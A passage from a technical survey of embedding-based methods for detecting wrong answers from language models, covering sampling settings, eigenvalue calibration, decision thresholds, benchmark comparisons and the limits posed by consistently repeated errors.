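| 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| 2.0 | 0.644 | 0.664 |

The figures for effective rank slightly overstate its performance, because each is the best of four choices of layer. At temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the best other method is to ask the model whether its own answer is false, which doesn't depend on spread. Chen and colleagues also found that EigenScore's performance dropped sharply at temperatures above 1. Changing top-k, which limits the model to the *k* most probable tokens, made little difference.

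Sampling more answers makes a rare alternative more likely to appear. If the model gives a second answer 10% of the time, the chance of missing it is 59% with five answers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore's performance on Natural Questions improved up to about 15 answers and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues found that effective rank's average AUROC for Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 0.764 with 10 answers to 0.779 with 15 and 0.783 with 20. The gain was largest on SQuAD (0.721 to 0.760), but the AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.788 to 0.779.

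The number of answers can also change the scale of a score. The Radial Dispersion Score of Nguyen and colleagues is a sum over answers, so twenty answers give roughly twice the score of ten. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses the mean distance instead, which removes most of this effect. The trace does not depend on the number of answers, on average, if the divisor is *n* − 1. If the divisor is *n*, the trace is on average 20% too low for five answers and 5% too low for twenty.

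### Layer, encoder and answer length

For LLaMA-7B on CoQA, Chen and colleagues found that hidden states from the middle layers detected errors much better than those from the earliest or final layers. They also concluded that the last token works better than an average over tokens, but they took the last token from the middle layer and the average from the final one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

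Wang and colleagues found much smaller differences between layers. With ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, the average AUROC was 0.764 for the middle layer, 0.760 for the middle five, 0.763 for the last and 0.759 for the last five. They used a different model and different datasets, so the best layer may depend on both.

Middle layers also do well on other tasks. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, tested hidden states on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. Pythia 410M averaged 49.8% with the last layer and 53.3% with the best layer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 64.7% and 66.8%. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the best layer was chosen from the test results.

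The choice between two good encoders may matter less than the choice between hidden states and encoder embeddings, where the AUROC gap was nearly 0.15 in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiments in *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* with a second encoder. Over six combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC of one score changed by at most 0.010 and that of another by at most 0.022. However, two encoders that rank questions equally well can still need different thresholds.

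Answer length matters especially with mean pooling, which dilutes a difference at one token. If the hidden states of two answers differ at only one token, the variance is 400 times smaller for sixty-token answers than for three-token ones, because variance depends on squared distance. But longer answers leave more room for differences in wording, which raise the variance. A threshold that suits one-word answers may therefore be wrong for paragraphs.

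### Rank and the added constant

The covariance matrix of *n* answers has rank at most *n* − 1 because the centred embeddings add up to zero. Any further eigenvalues are 0, so the log-determinant needs the added constant α.

Each zero then contributes log α. The zeros that every question shares don't affect the ranking. But each exact repeat of an answer creates another zero, so α determines how strongly repeats lower the score. The table compares an eigenvalue of 0 with one of 0.01, which might come from a slight change of wording:

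| Constant | Measure | Natural log of the constant | Drop when 0.01 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | EigenScore | −6.9 | 2.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | Centred Semantic Volume in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models* | −13.8 | 9.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | Original Semantic Volume | −23.0 | 18.4 |

With the smallest constant, the difference between repeating an answer and slightly rewording it counts almost eight times as much as with the largest. (EigenScore also divides by the number of answers and, because of its unusual centring, can have *n* non-zero eigenvalues.)

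The effect of α also depends on the length of the embeddings. Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B from whom the United States won its independence. The ten answers were all "britain", "england" or "great britain", and the EigenScore was −2.23, below the alarm threshold of −1.74. If another model gave the same answers but its embeddings were ten times as long, the eigenvalues would be 100 times as large. With α still at 0.001, the score would be −1.63, which is above the threshold. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 prevents this.

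### Anisotropy

Embeddings are anisotropic when they lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. Such embeddings share a large common component, which raises the cosine similarity of every pair, even of unrelated texts. For example, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9 because of the shared 3, without which they would be perpendicular.

If an encoder gives unrelated texts a cosine similarity of 0.8, one minus the average cosine will rarely exceed 0.2, and a penalty for cosines below 0.5 will almost never apply. The AUROC of the average may not fall, since AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked.

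A common component also distorts eigenvalues. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes an ideal case in which the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products equal the numbers of answers with each meaning. For the invented split over Balfour's successor, the eigenvalues would be 6, 3 and 1. This requires answers with the same name to have identical embeddings and answers with different names to have perpendicular ones. If the embeddings for different names instead have a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalues are about 7.4, 1.9 and 0.6, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

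One remedy is to centre the embeddings by subtracting the mean embedding of many varied reference texts before calculating cosines. If that mean is (3, 0, 0), the cosine in the example falls from 0.9 to 0. Centring moves all the vectors by the same amount, which preserves the distances between them, so it doesn't change the trace unless one then rescales the embeddings to length 1.

Whitening goes further by also equalising the variance in every direction:

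*w* = *C*_ref^(−1/2) (*x* − μ_ref)

Here μ_ref and *C*_ref are the mean and covariance matrix of the reference collection. Whitening stops a few directions from dominating the cosines, but it also magnifies directions with little variation, which may contain mostly noise. The reference collection can't be the answers to one question, because whitening ten different answers with their own covariance would normally give them a variance of 1 in each of nine directions, so every such set would have a trace of 9.

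Whether an encoder needs whitening is partly a matter of judgement. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, used an encoder to compare GPT-5.2's reasoning about possible drug side effects with that of experts. Texts about different questions had cosine similarities of about 0.30 to 0.40, which Heckmann and colleagues considered low enough to skip whitening. Some of this similarity may be genuine, since all the texts were about drug safety.

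### Concentration

Cosines also depend on the number of dimensions. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives this for random vectors whose *m* entries are independent and average zero. Their dot product is a sum of *m* random terms, so its standard deviation grows as √*m*. The product of their lengths grows as *m*. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about √*m*/*m*, or 1/√*m*:

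| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine |
|---|---|
| 384 | 0.051 |
| 768 | 0.036 |
| 1,536 | 0.026 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 |

A cosine of 0.1 is thus about 2 standard deviations above zero with 384 dimensions, but 6.4 with 4,096. The standard deviation of distances relative to their mean also falls as 1/√*m*, which can make nearest neighbours unstable. If the closest and second-closest stored examples have almost the same cosine with the input, a tiny change to the input can swap them.

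Lopez Fune's experiments use only synthetic data. The entries of real embeddings are often correlated, so cosines between unrelated texts can vary more than the 1/√*m* expected for random vectors.

Because of anisotropy and concentration, a similarity threshold set for one encoder doesn't carry over to another and needs to be reset. In the study by Heckmann and colleagues, a cosine of 0.35 was typical for texts about different questions, but for random vectors with 768 dimensions it would be almost ten standard deviations above zero.

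### Calibrating eigenvalues

One way to make scores more comparable is calibration, which adjusts a model's stated confidence to match what actually happens. Gruber and colleagues apply it to eigenvalues. They average the products of *m* answer embeddings *x*ᵢ of length 1 with themselves:

*D* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

The eigenvalues of *D* add up to 1, so Gruber and colleagues treat them as probabilities of different meanings. The largest eigenvalue is 1 if all the answers have the same embedding and 1/*m* if all the embeddings are perpendicular. Estimates of it from few answers tend to be too high, and a single answer always gives 1. The estimate was close to its long-run value with about 20 or more answers.

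In one example, Phi-4 Mini gave 20 answers to the question of what Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood have in common. Eight correctly named the film industry, and 12 wrongly focused on film-making in the Indian subcontinent. The largest eigenvalue was 0.81, although the more common answer made up only 60% of the set. The formula would also give 0.81 if the answers within each group were identical and the embeddings of the two groups had a cosine of 0.60.

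To correct such high values, Gruber and colleagues raise every eigenvalue λᵢ to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to 1:

λᵢ′ = λᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ λⱼ^(1/*T*)

This *T* is also called a temperature, but it acts on the eigenvalues after sampling. Values above 1 make the eigenvalues more equal. In the Bollywood example, a *T* of 2.51 lowers the largest eigenvalue from 0.81 to 0.29.

They chose *T* using 300 questions per dataset, with 100 answers to each, by minimising the average loss:

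loss = −Σᵢ (*y* · *e*ᵢ)² log λᵢ′

Here *y* is the embedding of the reference answer and *e*ᵢ is the eigenvector for λᵢ. The loss is high when the reference answer points in a direction where the model's answers have little weight. With perfect calibration, the average loss equals the average entropy of the eigenvalues, so the entropy predicts how far the model's answers will be from the reference answers.

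The best *T* was above 1 for all three models on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically overconfident. But some of the apparent overconfidence may come from wording, because a correct answer phrased differently from the reference also raises the loss.

They then tested the calibration on about 1,700 other questions per dataset, with 20 answers per question. For Phi-4 Mini on TriviaQA, the calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and observed largest eigenvalues from 0.36 to 0.21. Adjusting the sampling temperature reduced the gap only to 0.30.

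The observed eigenvalue is hard to measure because each question has only one reference answer. Gruber and colleagues therefore group questions with similar matrices *D* and calculate the largest eigenvalue of the reference answers in each group. A model that was always right and consistent would have an eigenvalue of 1 for each question, but a group of different reference answers would have a lower one, so the model would look overconfident. This problem is smaller when the grouped questions are more similar, but the average similarity between matrices in a group was only 0.32 to 0.49.

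Calibration can also change which questions look least certain. Two questions might both have a largest eigenvalue of 0.6, but the first has one other eigenvalue of 0.4 and the second has four others of 0.1 each. With *T* = 2, the largest eigenvalue becomes 0.55 for the first and 0.38 for the second. For Phi-4 on Natural Questions, calibration raised the AUROC of the largest eigenvalue from 0.742 to 0.794. Across all models, datasets and both eigenvalue scores, however, AUROC improved in only 8 of 12 comparisons with the first encoder and 6 of 12 with the second.

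The calibration method fits the eigenvalues to the embeddings of reference answers, so a calibrated eigenvalue of 0.29 doesn't mean that an answer has a 29% chance of being right. In tests, calibration also brought the eigenvalues closer to the share of correct answers, but a user who needs a known error rate still needs to check the scores against labelled answers.

### From a score to a decision

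The simplest rule flags every answer whose score exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold of −1.74 by maximising √(share of wrong answers flagged × share of right answers not flagged). Li and colleagues also use labelled examples to set the threshold for Semantic Volume, but very few of them. Small sets make the result uncertain. If a threshold flags 35 of 50 wrong answers, the standard error of that 70% rate is about 6.5 percentage points.

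The correctness labels depend on a threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised the ROUGE-L score required for a correct answer on CoQA from 0.3 to 0.7, EigenScore's AUROC rose from 0.764 to 0.835. Most choices of layer or sample size changed the AUROC by less.

As a hypothetical case, suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that a detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones:

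| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 200 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 600 | 660 |

Most of the answers the detector flags are right, and it misses 60 wrong ones. If only 40 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would flag 28 wrong answers and 240 right ones, so only about one flagged answer in ten would be wrong. The AUROC could be the same in both cases, since it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

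Whether to review flagged answers depends on how bad an uncorrected error is compared with the work of a review. If a person reviews every flagged answer and corrects every error among them, the first case requires 340 reviews and leaves 60 errors. Suppose an uncorrected error is as bad as doing *c* reviews. The total burden, measured in reviews, is then 340 + 60*c* with the detector, 200*c* with no reviews and 1,000 with a review of every answer. The detector gives the lowest total only if *c* is between about 2.4 and 11.

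The system can also abstain by withholding the flagged answers. In the first case, this raises accuracy on the remaining answers from 80% to 91%, but users lose 200 correct answers.

A third option is to resample, but repeating the test until a question passes weakens the detector. Suppose an unstable question has a 20% chance of falling below the threshold, and so passing, with any one sample set. With up to three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 49%. Adding the new answers to the old ones and scoring the larger set avoids this problem, as long as the threshold suits the larger number of answers.

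## Comparisons with other error detectors

Embedding measures usually rank first in the papers that introduce them. They rank lower when other teams test them against other detectors, and their rank varies by task.

### EigenScore in a shared benchmark

*OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets cover question answering, summarisation, arithmetic, code and tool calls. All detectors score the same answers, and those that need samples use the same five per question, drawn at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, and the benchmark leaves out abstentions.

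The benchmark's version of EigenScore uses five samples at temperature 1, while the original uses ten at 0.5. The benchmark also averages each answer's last-layer hidden states instead of taking the last token's hidden state from the middle layer. Both versions set α to 0.001, but the benchmark's description of the method doesn't include the original's feature clipping.

With these settings, EigenScore's AUROC over all datasets ranged from 0.61 to 0.65 across the four models. It ranked between 11th and 13th of 17 (one detector has two versions). The averages over the four models for ten of the detectors were:

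| Detector | What it uses | Trained on labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden states of one answer | Yes | 0.755 |
| MIND | Hidden states of one answer | Yes | 0.753 |
| PRISM | Hidden states after a guiding prompt | Yes | 0.721 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own answer | No | 0.698 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | No | 0.682 |
| LN-Entropy | Probabilities of the samples | No | 0.665 |
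| SelfCheckGPT | Contradictions between the answer and the samples | No | 0.655 |
| Word overlap | Shared words among the samples | No | 0.645 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of the samples | No | 0.624 |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of the samples | No | 0.599 |

Perplexity uses only the answer shown to the user, yet it beat all the sample-comparison methods in the table. Word overlap also beat EigenScore on all four models. In the original tests, EigenScore's lead over word overlap was clearest on CoQA and SQuAD, where EigenScore reached 0.804 and 0.815. In OpenHalDet, EigenScore averaged 0.620 on CoQA and 0.651 on a later version of SQuAD, compared with 0.632 and 0.672 for word overlap. The models, sampling, layer, pooling and grading all changed between the two tests, so it is unclear which change removed the lead.

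EigenScore did worst on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset where the prompt asks for only the letter of the chosen option. Its AUROC there was between 0.50 and 0.53 for every model. Word overlap reached 0.66 and 0.68 for the two Llama models on the same samples, so those samples contained a signal that EigenScore did not detect. On summaries, EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.54.

Results on code were very different. EigenScore had the highest AUROC of the 17 detectors on Llama-3.1-8B (0.721) and nearly tied for the highest on Llama-3.2-3B (0.774), but ranked 14th on Qwen3-14B (0.537). A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that EigenScore will work well on another.

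The benchmark's figures should be read with caution. No AUROC in its tables is below 0.50, although many are close to it. A detector with no signal should score below 0.50 about half the time by chance, so the direction of some scores may have been reversed after the fact. That would make weak detectors, including EigenScore on multiple-choice questions, look better than they are. HaloScope, a trained detector, also has identical results to two decimal places for both Llama models on 9 of the 17 datasets, which is unlikely for two different models.

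Some of the test sets also seem to be tiny. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, every AUROC is a multiple of 1/128, as we would expect from 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer with ties counting as half. Eight wrong and eight right answers would give 64 pairs. The overall average still gives this dataset the same weight as any other.

### Spread and vote counts on audio and images

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, from October 2026, tests models that accept audio, images and video as well as text. Its main method scores the model's written reasoning by how similar the steps are to one another and to the audio or images in the question. The two baselines, the Radial Dispersion Score and Semantic Volume, were considerably stronger than the team expected.

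Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and MiniCPM-o 4.5 each answered every question six times. Another language model grouped the answers by meaning, and each detector scored the answer from the largest group. The simplest detector was the vote share, which is the fraction of the six answers in that group. These were the AUROCs for the vote share and the Radial Dispersion Score (RDS):

| Questions | Gemini, RDS | Gemini, vote share | MiniCPM, RDS | MiniCPM, vote share |
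|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.665 | 0.451 | 0.712 | 0.724 |
| Images and video | 0.617 | 0.723 | 0.596 | 0.676 |
| Mixed, multiple choice | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.498 | 0.546 |
| Mixed, open answers | 0.589 | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.678 |
| Average | 0.604 | 0.593 | 0.576 | 0.656 |

Semantic Volume was within 0.02 of RDS in every case. By average AUROC, the two ranked fourth and fifth of 13 methods for Gemini but came last for MiniCPM. Their good result for Gemini comes entirely from the audio questions, where wrong answers tended to have larger vote shares than right ones. On the other three sets, RDS averaged 0.583 for Gemini, compared with 0.640 for the vote share.

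The omnimodal study also tests whether spread adds anything to the vote count, by comparing only questions with the same vote share. Vote share scores exactly 0.5 in this test because it can't separate such questions. RDS reached 0.751 on Gemini's audio questions, 0.639 on MiniCPM's audio questions and 0.573 on its visual ones. In the other five combinations, the 95% interval for RDS included 0.5. The distances between answers therefore contain some information that the vote count doesn't capture, but mainly for audio.

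This study provides some evidence against generally preferring encoder embeddings to hidden states, although encoder embeddings did much better in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. UMPIRE, which adjusts Semantic Volume using the model's hidden states, averaged 0.657 for MiniCPM, compared with 0.588 for Semantic Volume from encoder embeddings. UMPIRE also changes the formula, so the use of hidden states may explain only part of the gap.

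The methods did not always score the same answer, because each used its own scores to break ties for the largest group. Ties occurred on 28.9% of questions for Gemini and 14.2% for MiniCPM, so some of the differences in AUROC may come from the methods scoring different answers.

### Average similarity and token probability

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* includes the simplest low-similarity measure, the average similarity over all pairs of answers. The team also considered the variance and the minimum of the similarities, but chose the average because they found it simple and effective. They tested one model, Llama 3.2 3B, at temperature 0.7. The average used five samples per question, and CoCoA, which multiplies improbability by dissimilarity, used ten. The AUROCs were:

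| Measure | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.573 | 0.700 |
| Average similarity, five separate samples | 0.758 | 0.793 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.836 | 0.841 |
| CoCoA | 0.844 | 0.841 |

Average similarity was better at detecting errors than the model's stated confidence, but not better than the probability of its answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the measures scored different answers. On TriviaQA, 51% of the answers scored by average similarity were correct, compared with 61% of those scored by probability. On SQuAD, the test of stated confidence covered 638 questions, while the tests of the other three measures covered 310. Those three tests each included about 34 to 52 wrong answers, so differences of a few hundredths between the three measures could be due to chance.

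The paper describes measuring similarity either by the cosine between encoder embeddings or with a classifier for logical implication. It doesn't specify which one produced the results for average similarity, so those results are only indirect evidence about embeddings.

Adding similarity to probability, as CoCoA does, did not always help. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the AUROC was 0.838 for probability alone and 0.786 for CoCoA. On yes-or-no questions, CoCoA did slightly better, at 0.687 compared with 0.673.

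### When the model reasons before answering

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how prompting for this reasoning affects error detection. They first tried to detect errors on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, reasoning raised accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% but lowered the AUROC of these probabilities from 0.860 to 0.774.

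One explanation is that the reasoning commits the model to an answer before it writes that answer. The final token then has a high probability even if the reasoning is wrong. Sampling can avoid part of this problem, because each sample can take a different line of reasoning.

In one example, a model asked for Walter Matthau's first film gave a wrong answer after claiming to rely on sources such as IMDb. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. But 3 of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore named the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, so disagreement between samples was still a warning sign.

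In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues combined eight detectors with three reasoning prompts, four models, four datasets and two ways of grading. Reasoning lowered the AUROC in 440 of these 768 settings. Each grading method covers 48 settings per detector, and the number in which the AUROC fell was:

| Detector | Graded by matching text | Graded by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 20 | 28 |
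| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 35 | 21 |
| Attention score | 18 | 23 |
| Perplexity | 41 | 23 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that consistency-based methods are more robust to reasoning. The counts support this for EigenScore when answers are graded by text matching, but not when they are graded by meaning, where EigenScore's AUROC fell more often than perplexity's. Across both kinds of grading, EigenScore's AUROC fell in exactly half of the settings. The counts also don't reflect the size of each change, so a fall of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.1.

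Reasoning may lower AUROC by correcting the easy mistakes and leaving wrong answers that were already harder to detect. A lower AUROC therefore doesn't prove that reasoning makes the same errors harder to detect. Testing this would require comparing only questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning.

### Testing the assumption behind the measures

All of these measures assume that a right answer is more similar to the model's other answers than a wrong one is. In *The Consistency Hypothesis*, Xiao and colleagues turn this assumption into three statements that one can test:

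- A right answer is more similar to other right answers than a wrong answer is to right answers.
- Right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- A right answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only the third is directly useful for detecting errors, because the first two require someone to know which answers are right.

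The third statement can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose six of ten answers name Asquith as Balfour's successor, three correctly name Campbell-Bannerman, and one names Lloyd George. Let the similarity between two answers be 1 if they give the same name and 0 otherwise. The right answers all match each other and match no wrong answer, so the first statement holds. The second also holds, because only 15 of the 21 pairs of wrong answers match. But a right answer has an average similarity of 2/9, or 0.22, to the other nine answers, while the wrong answers average 0.48. The assumption fails when most of the wrong answers agree and outnumber the right ones.

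Xiao and colleagues test each statement on real answers by comparing the mean similarity for right answers with the mean for wrong answers, using a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. They can run this test on a single question, a group of questions or a whole dataset. For 30 answers per question from a Granite model on CoQA, the mean was clearly higher for right answers under all three statements.

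This result is for the whole dataset. A single question may not provide enough data for a significant result, and if its answers are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare. Xiao and colleagues therefore divide each dataset into more and more groups, and record the largest number of groups at which at least 80% still pass. A dataset that passes only when the groups are large supports the assumption on average, but gives less reason to trust a score for one question.

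The 435 pairs among 30 answers are not independent, because each answer appears in 29 of them, so an ordinary t-test can make the evidence look stronger than it is. These comparisons measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the share of words two answers have in common. An encoder that places different names close together could fail the same test on the same answers.

### Spread compared with trained detectors

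EigenScore uses hidden states only to measure how spread out several answers are. The trained detectors in *OpenHalDet* use the hidden states of a single answer, and they learn from labelled examples which hidden states tend to accompany wrong answers.

Suppose all five answers to one question have the embedding (1, 0), and all five answers to another have (0, 1). Both sets have a spread of 0, so a measure of spread treats the two questions the same. A trained detector can flag the second question if wrong answers in its labelled examples usually lie near (0, 1).

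SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on final-layer hidden states, had an average AUROC 0.13 higher than EigenScore's. The benefit depended on the task:

| Task | EigenScore | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 0.641 | 0.892 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.511 | 0.712 |
| Code | 0.665 | 0.666 |

SAPLMA is also cheaper to run once trained, because it doesn't need extra samples.

Training on labels did not always produce a better detector. ICR Probe, which learns from attention and from changes in the hidden states between layers, averaged 0.595, below EigenScore. SEP, a simple classifier that also uses hidden states, scored 0.778 for Llama-3.1-8B but 0.622 for Qwen3-8B. MIND varied much less, scoring 0.742 to 0.757 across the four models.

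These results don't show whether a trained detector works on a new kind of question, because OpenHalDet trained each detector on 60% of a dataset and tested it on another 20% of the same dataset. A detector could do well by learning features of that dataset, or even patterns in how GPT-4o-mini judges answers. Cheng and colleagues left trained detectors out of their study because such detectors have limited ability to generalise across tasks and domains. Unlike trained detectors, spread needs no labels to rank answers.

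Labels can also help combine signals. In the omnimodal study, using labelled answers to choose among the reasoning scores for Gemini gave an average AUROC of 0.608, about the same as the 0.610 from choosing one score in advance, because the scores were too similar for the choice to matter. But adding RDS and Semantic Volume to a classifier trained on the reasoning scores raised its average AUROC from 0.601 to 0.643. The classifier used roughly 150 labelled questions for each of the four sets. The gain came almost entirely from audio, and the AUROC fell slightly on both mixed sets.

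### Different grading, different results

AUROCs from different studies are hard to compare because the studies grade answers differently. OpenHalDet uses a language model to grade them. To count an answer as correct, Chen and colleagues mainly required a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a reference answer, while Li and colleagues required a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.3.

Word overlap can mark wrong answers as correct and correct answers as wrong. Suppose the reference answer is "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" and an answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3. The wrong answer "Herbert Henry Asquith" shares one of its three words with the reference, so it scores 0.33 and counts as correct. The correct answer "It was Henry Campbell-Bannerman, who led the Liberal Party and took office in December 1905 after Balfour resigned" scores only 0.27 and counts as wrong, because most of its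 19 words are not in the reference.

Grading answers by word overlap can favour measures of spread, because longer answers often have a larger spread and are more likely to be marked wrong. A detector that responds only to length could then have an AUROC above 0.5 without detecting any real errors.

The grading method can greatly affect measured accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on the question-answering part of HaluEval, Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary step-by-step prompting raised accuracy from 30.3% to 36.6% under text matching, but from 39.9% to 77.4% when they graded by meaning. If every answer that passed text matching also passed by meaning, about 41% of the step-by-step answers were wrong under the first method and right under the second. A detector's AUROC under one method is a poor predictor of its AUROC under the other.

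Two studies could also report different AUROCs for the same detector, even with identical answers and scores, if they treat refusals differently. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" in all five samples. The spread is 0, so a measure of spread rates the answer as safe. This lowers the AUROC if the grader counts the refusal as wrong. OpenHalDet excludes refusals, so they don't affect its AUROC.

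## Wrong answers that show no instability

If a model answers "Asquith" to the Balfour question all ten times, the ten embeddings are identical. The embedding variance is 0, the average cosine is 1 and the effective rank is 1, as they would be if all ten answers were the correct "Campbell-Bannerman". No formula that uses only the differences between answers can separate the two cases. A better encoder wouldn't help, because any encoder gives identical texts identical embeddings.

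LLaMA-7B gave the same wrong answer, "the detroit red wings", ten times, and the EigenScore was far below the threshold for flagging an error. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric scores can also miss errors that a model repeats consistently.

### How stable errors limit AUROC

Let *s* be the share of wrong answers with no spread, and *r* the share of right answers with no spread. In the best case for the detector, every wrong answer with some spread scores higher than every right answer. A wrong answer with no spread can at best tie with a right answer that also has none, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The limit is therefore:

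maximum AUROC = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *r*/2

If no right answer has any spread and 68% of wrong answers have none either, the maximum is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5, or 0.66. It is lower if some right answers vary, because they then look less reliable than the stable errors:

| Wrong answers with no spread | Maximum AUROC if all right answers have no spread | Maximum AUROC if 80% of right answers have no spread |
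|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 68% | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Changing the alarm threshold can't solve the problem. In the last row, any threshold above 0 misses at least 68% of the wrong answers, and a threshold of 0 flags every answer.

### Confident errors in instruction-tuned models

The 68% figure comes from a study of confident errors, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared five base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 22,267 factual questions by greedy decoding. A wrong answer counted as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. For example, Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan, with a mean probability of 0.987. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 of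 the answers were wrong.

The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the instruction-tuned models made 560 to 2,061. The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The count for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B is 1,768 in one table and 924 in another.

Part of the increase in confident errors reflects higher confidence overall. In a series of Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints, successive stages of training raised the number of confident errors from 63 to 852 and confident right answers from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose, from about 4% to 13%.

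Huang and colleagues then sampled ten new answers to questions with confident errors. They compared the answers themselves and did not use embeddings. The table shows how often the errors persisted, and how well disagreement among the samples separated confident errors from confident right answers:

| Temperature | Errors that persisted, Mistral-7B | Errors that persisted, Qwen3-8B | AUROC of disagreement, Mistral-7B | AUROC of disagreement, Qwen3-8B |
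|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 0.512 | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 0.528 | 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 0.548 | 0.525 |

Raising the temperature made the wrong answers vary more but barely improved the AUROC, presumably because the right answers varied more too.

The meaning of "persisted" is unclear here. The main text describes 68.4% as the share of errors that the model reproduced on resampling, while the appendix describes the same figures as shares of individual samples. The appendix's description fits the data better. For Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.2, the average entropy of the ten answers was 0.142. If 96.1% of the errors had shown no variation, the other 3.9% would need an average entropy of 3.64, but the entropy of ten answers can't exceed 2.30 with natural logarithms or 3.32 with logarithms to base 2. The share of confident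 errors with no spread at temperature 0.7 is therefore probably below 68%, and the ceiling somewhat above 0.66.

### Why token probabilities do better

On the same confident answers, the entropy of the model's final next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen3-8B. The mean token probability did almost as well, at 0.661 and 0.723, even though every answer in the test had a mean of at least 0.95.

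One likely reason is that ten samples can easily miss an improbable answer. Suppose a model gives Saskatoon a probability of 0.96 and Regina 0.04. At temperature 1, the chance that Regina appears at least once in ten samples is 34%. Temperature 0.7 reduces Regina's probability to about 0.01 and this chance to about 10%. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set total probability. If that total is 90%, Regina can never appear. When the model's probabilities are available, the 0.04 is a sign of doubt that one can read without drawing any samples.

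The near-chance results for disagreement call for caution. In a related test, Huang and colleagues used confident errors that they had verified as stable over at least five samples. If they used the same errors here, that selection partly explains the poor result. Other figures in the same table also contradict the AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B. According to those figures, disagreement catches 95% of the errors while flagging only 8.2% of the right answers, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.87.

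Confident errors make up only 5% to 16% of the wrong answers from the five instruction-tuned models. Even if 68% of them had no spread, the maximum AUROC over all answers would fall only to about 0.94 in the worst case. Less confident errors can also be stable, so counting the stable answers among all errors is more informative.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD and found that all ten were identical for about 12% of the errors. This also gives a ceiling of 0.94, but semantic entropy reached only 0.705 for this model and dataset. The ceiling for semantic entropy is somewhat lower, because a model can also repeat one wrong answer in different words, but exact repeats still explain only a small part of the shortfall.

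### Certain errors on facts the model knows

A model can be consistently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in three steps:

1. They kept questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once by greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5.
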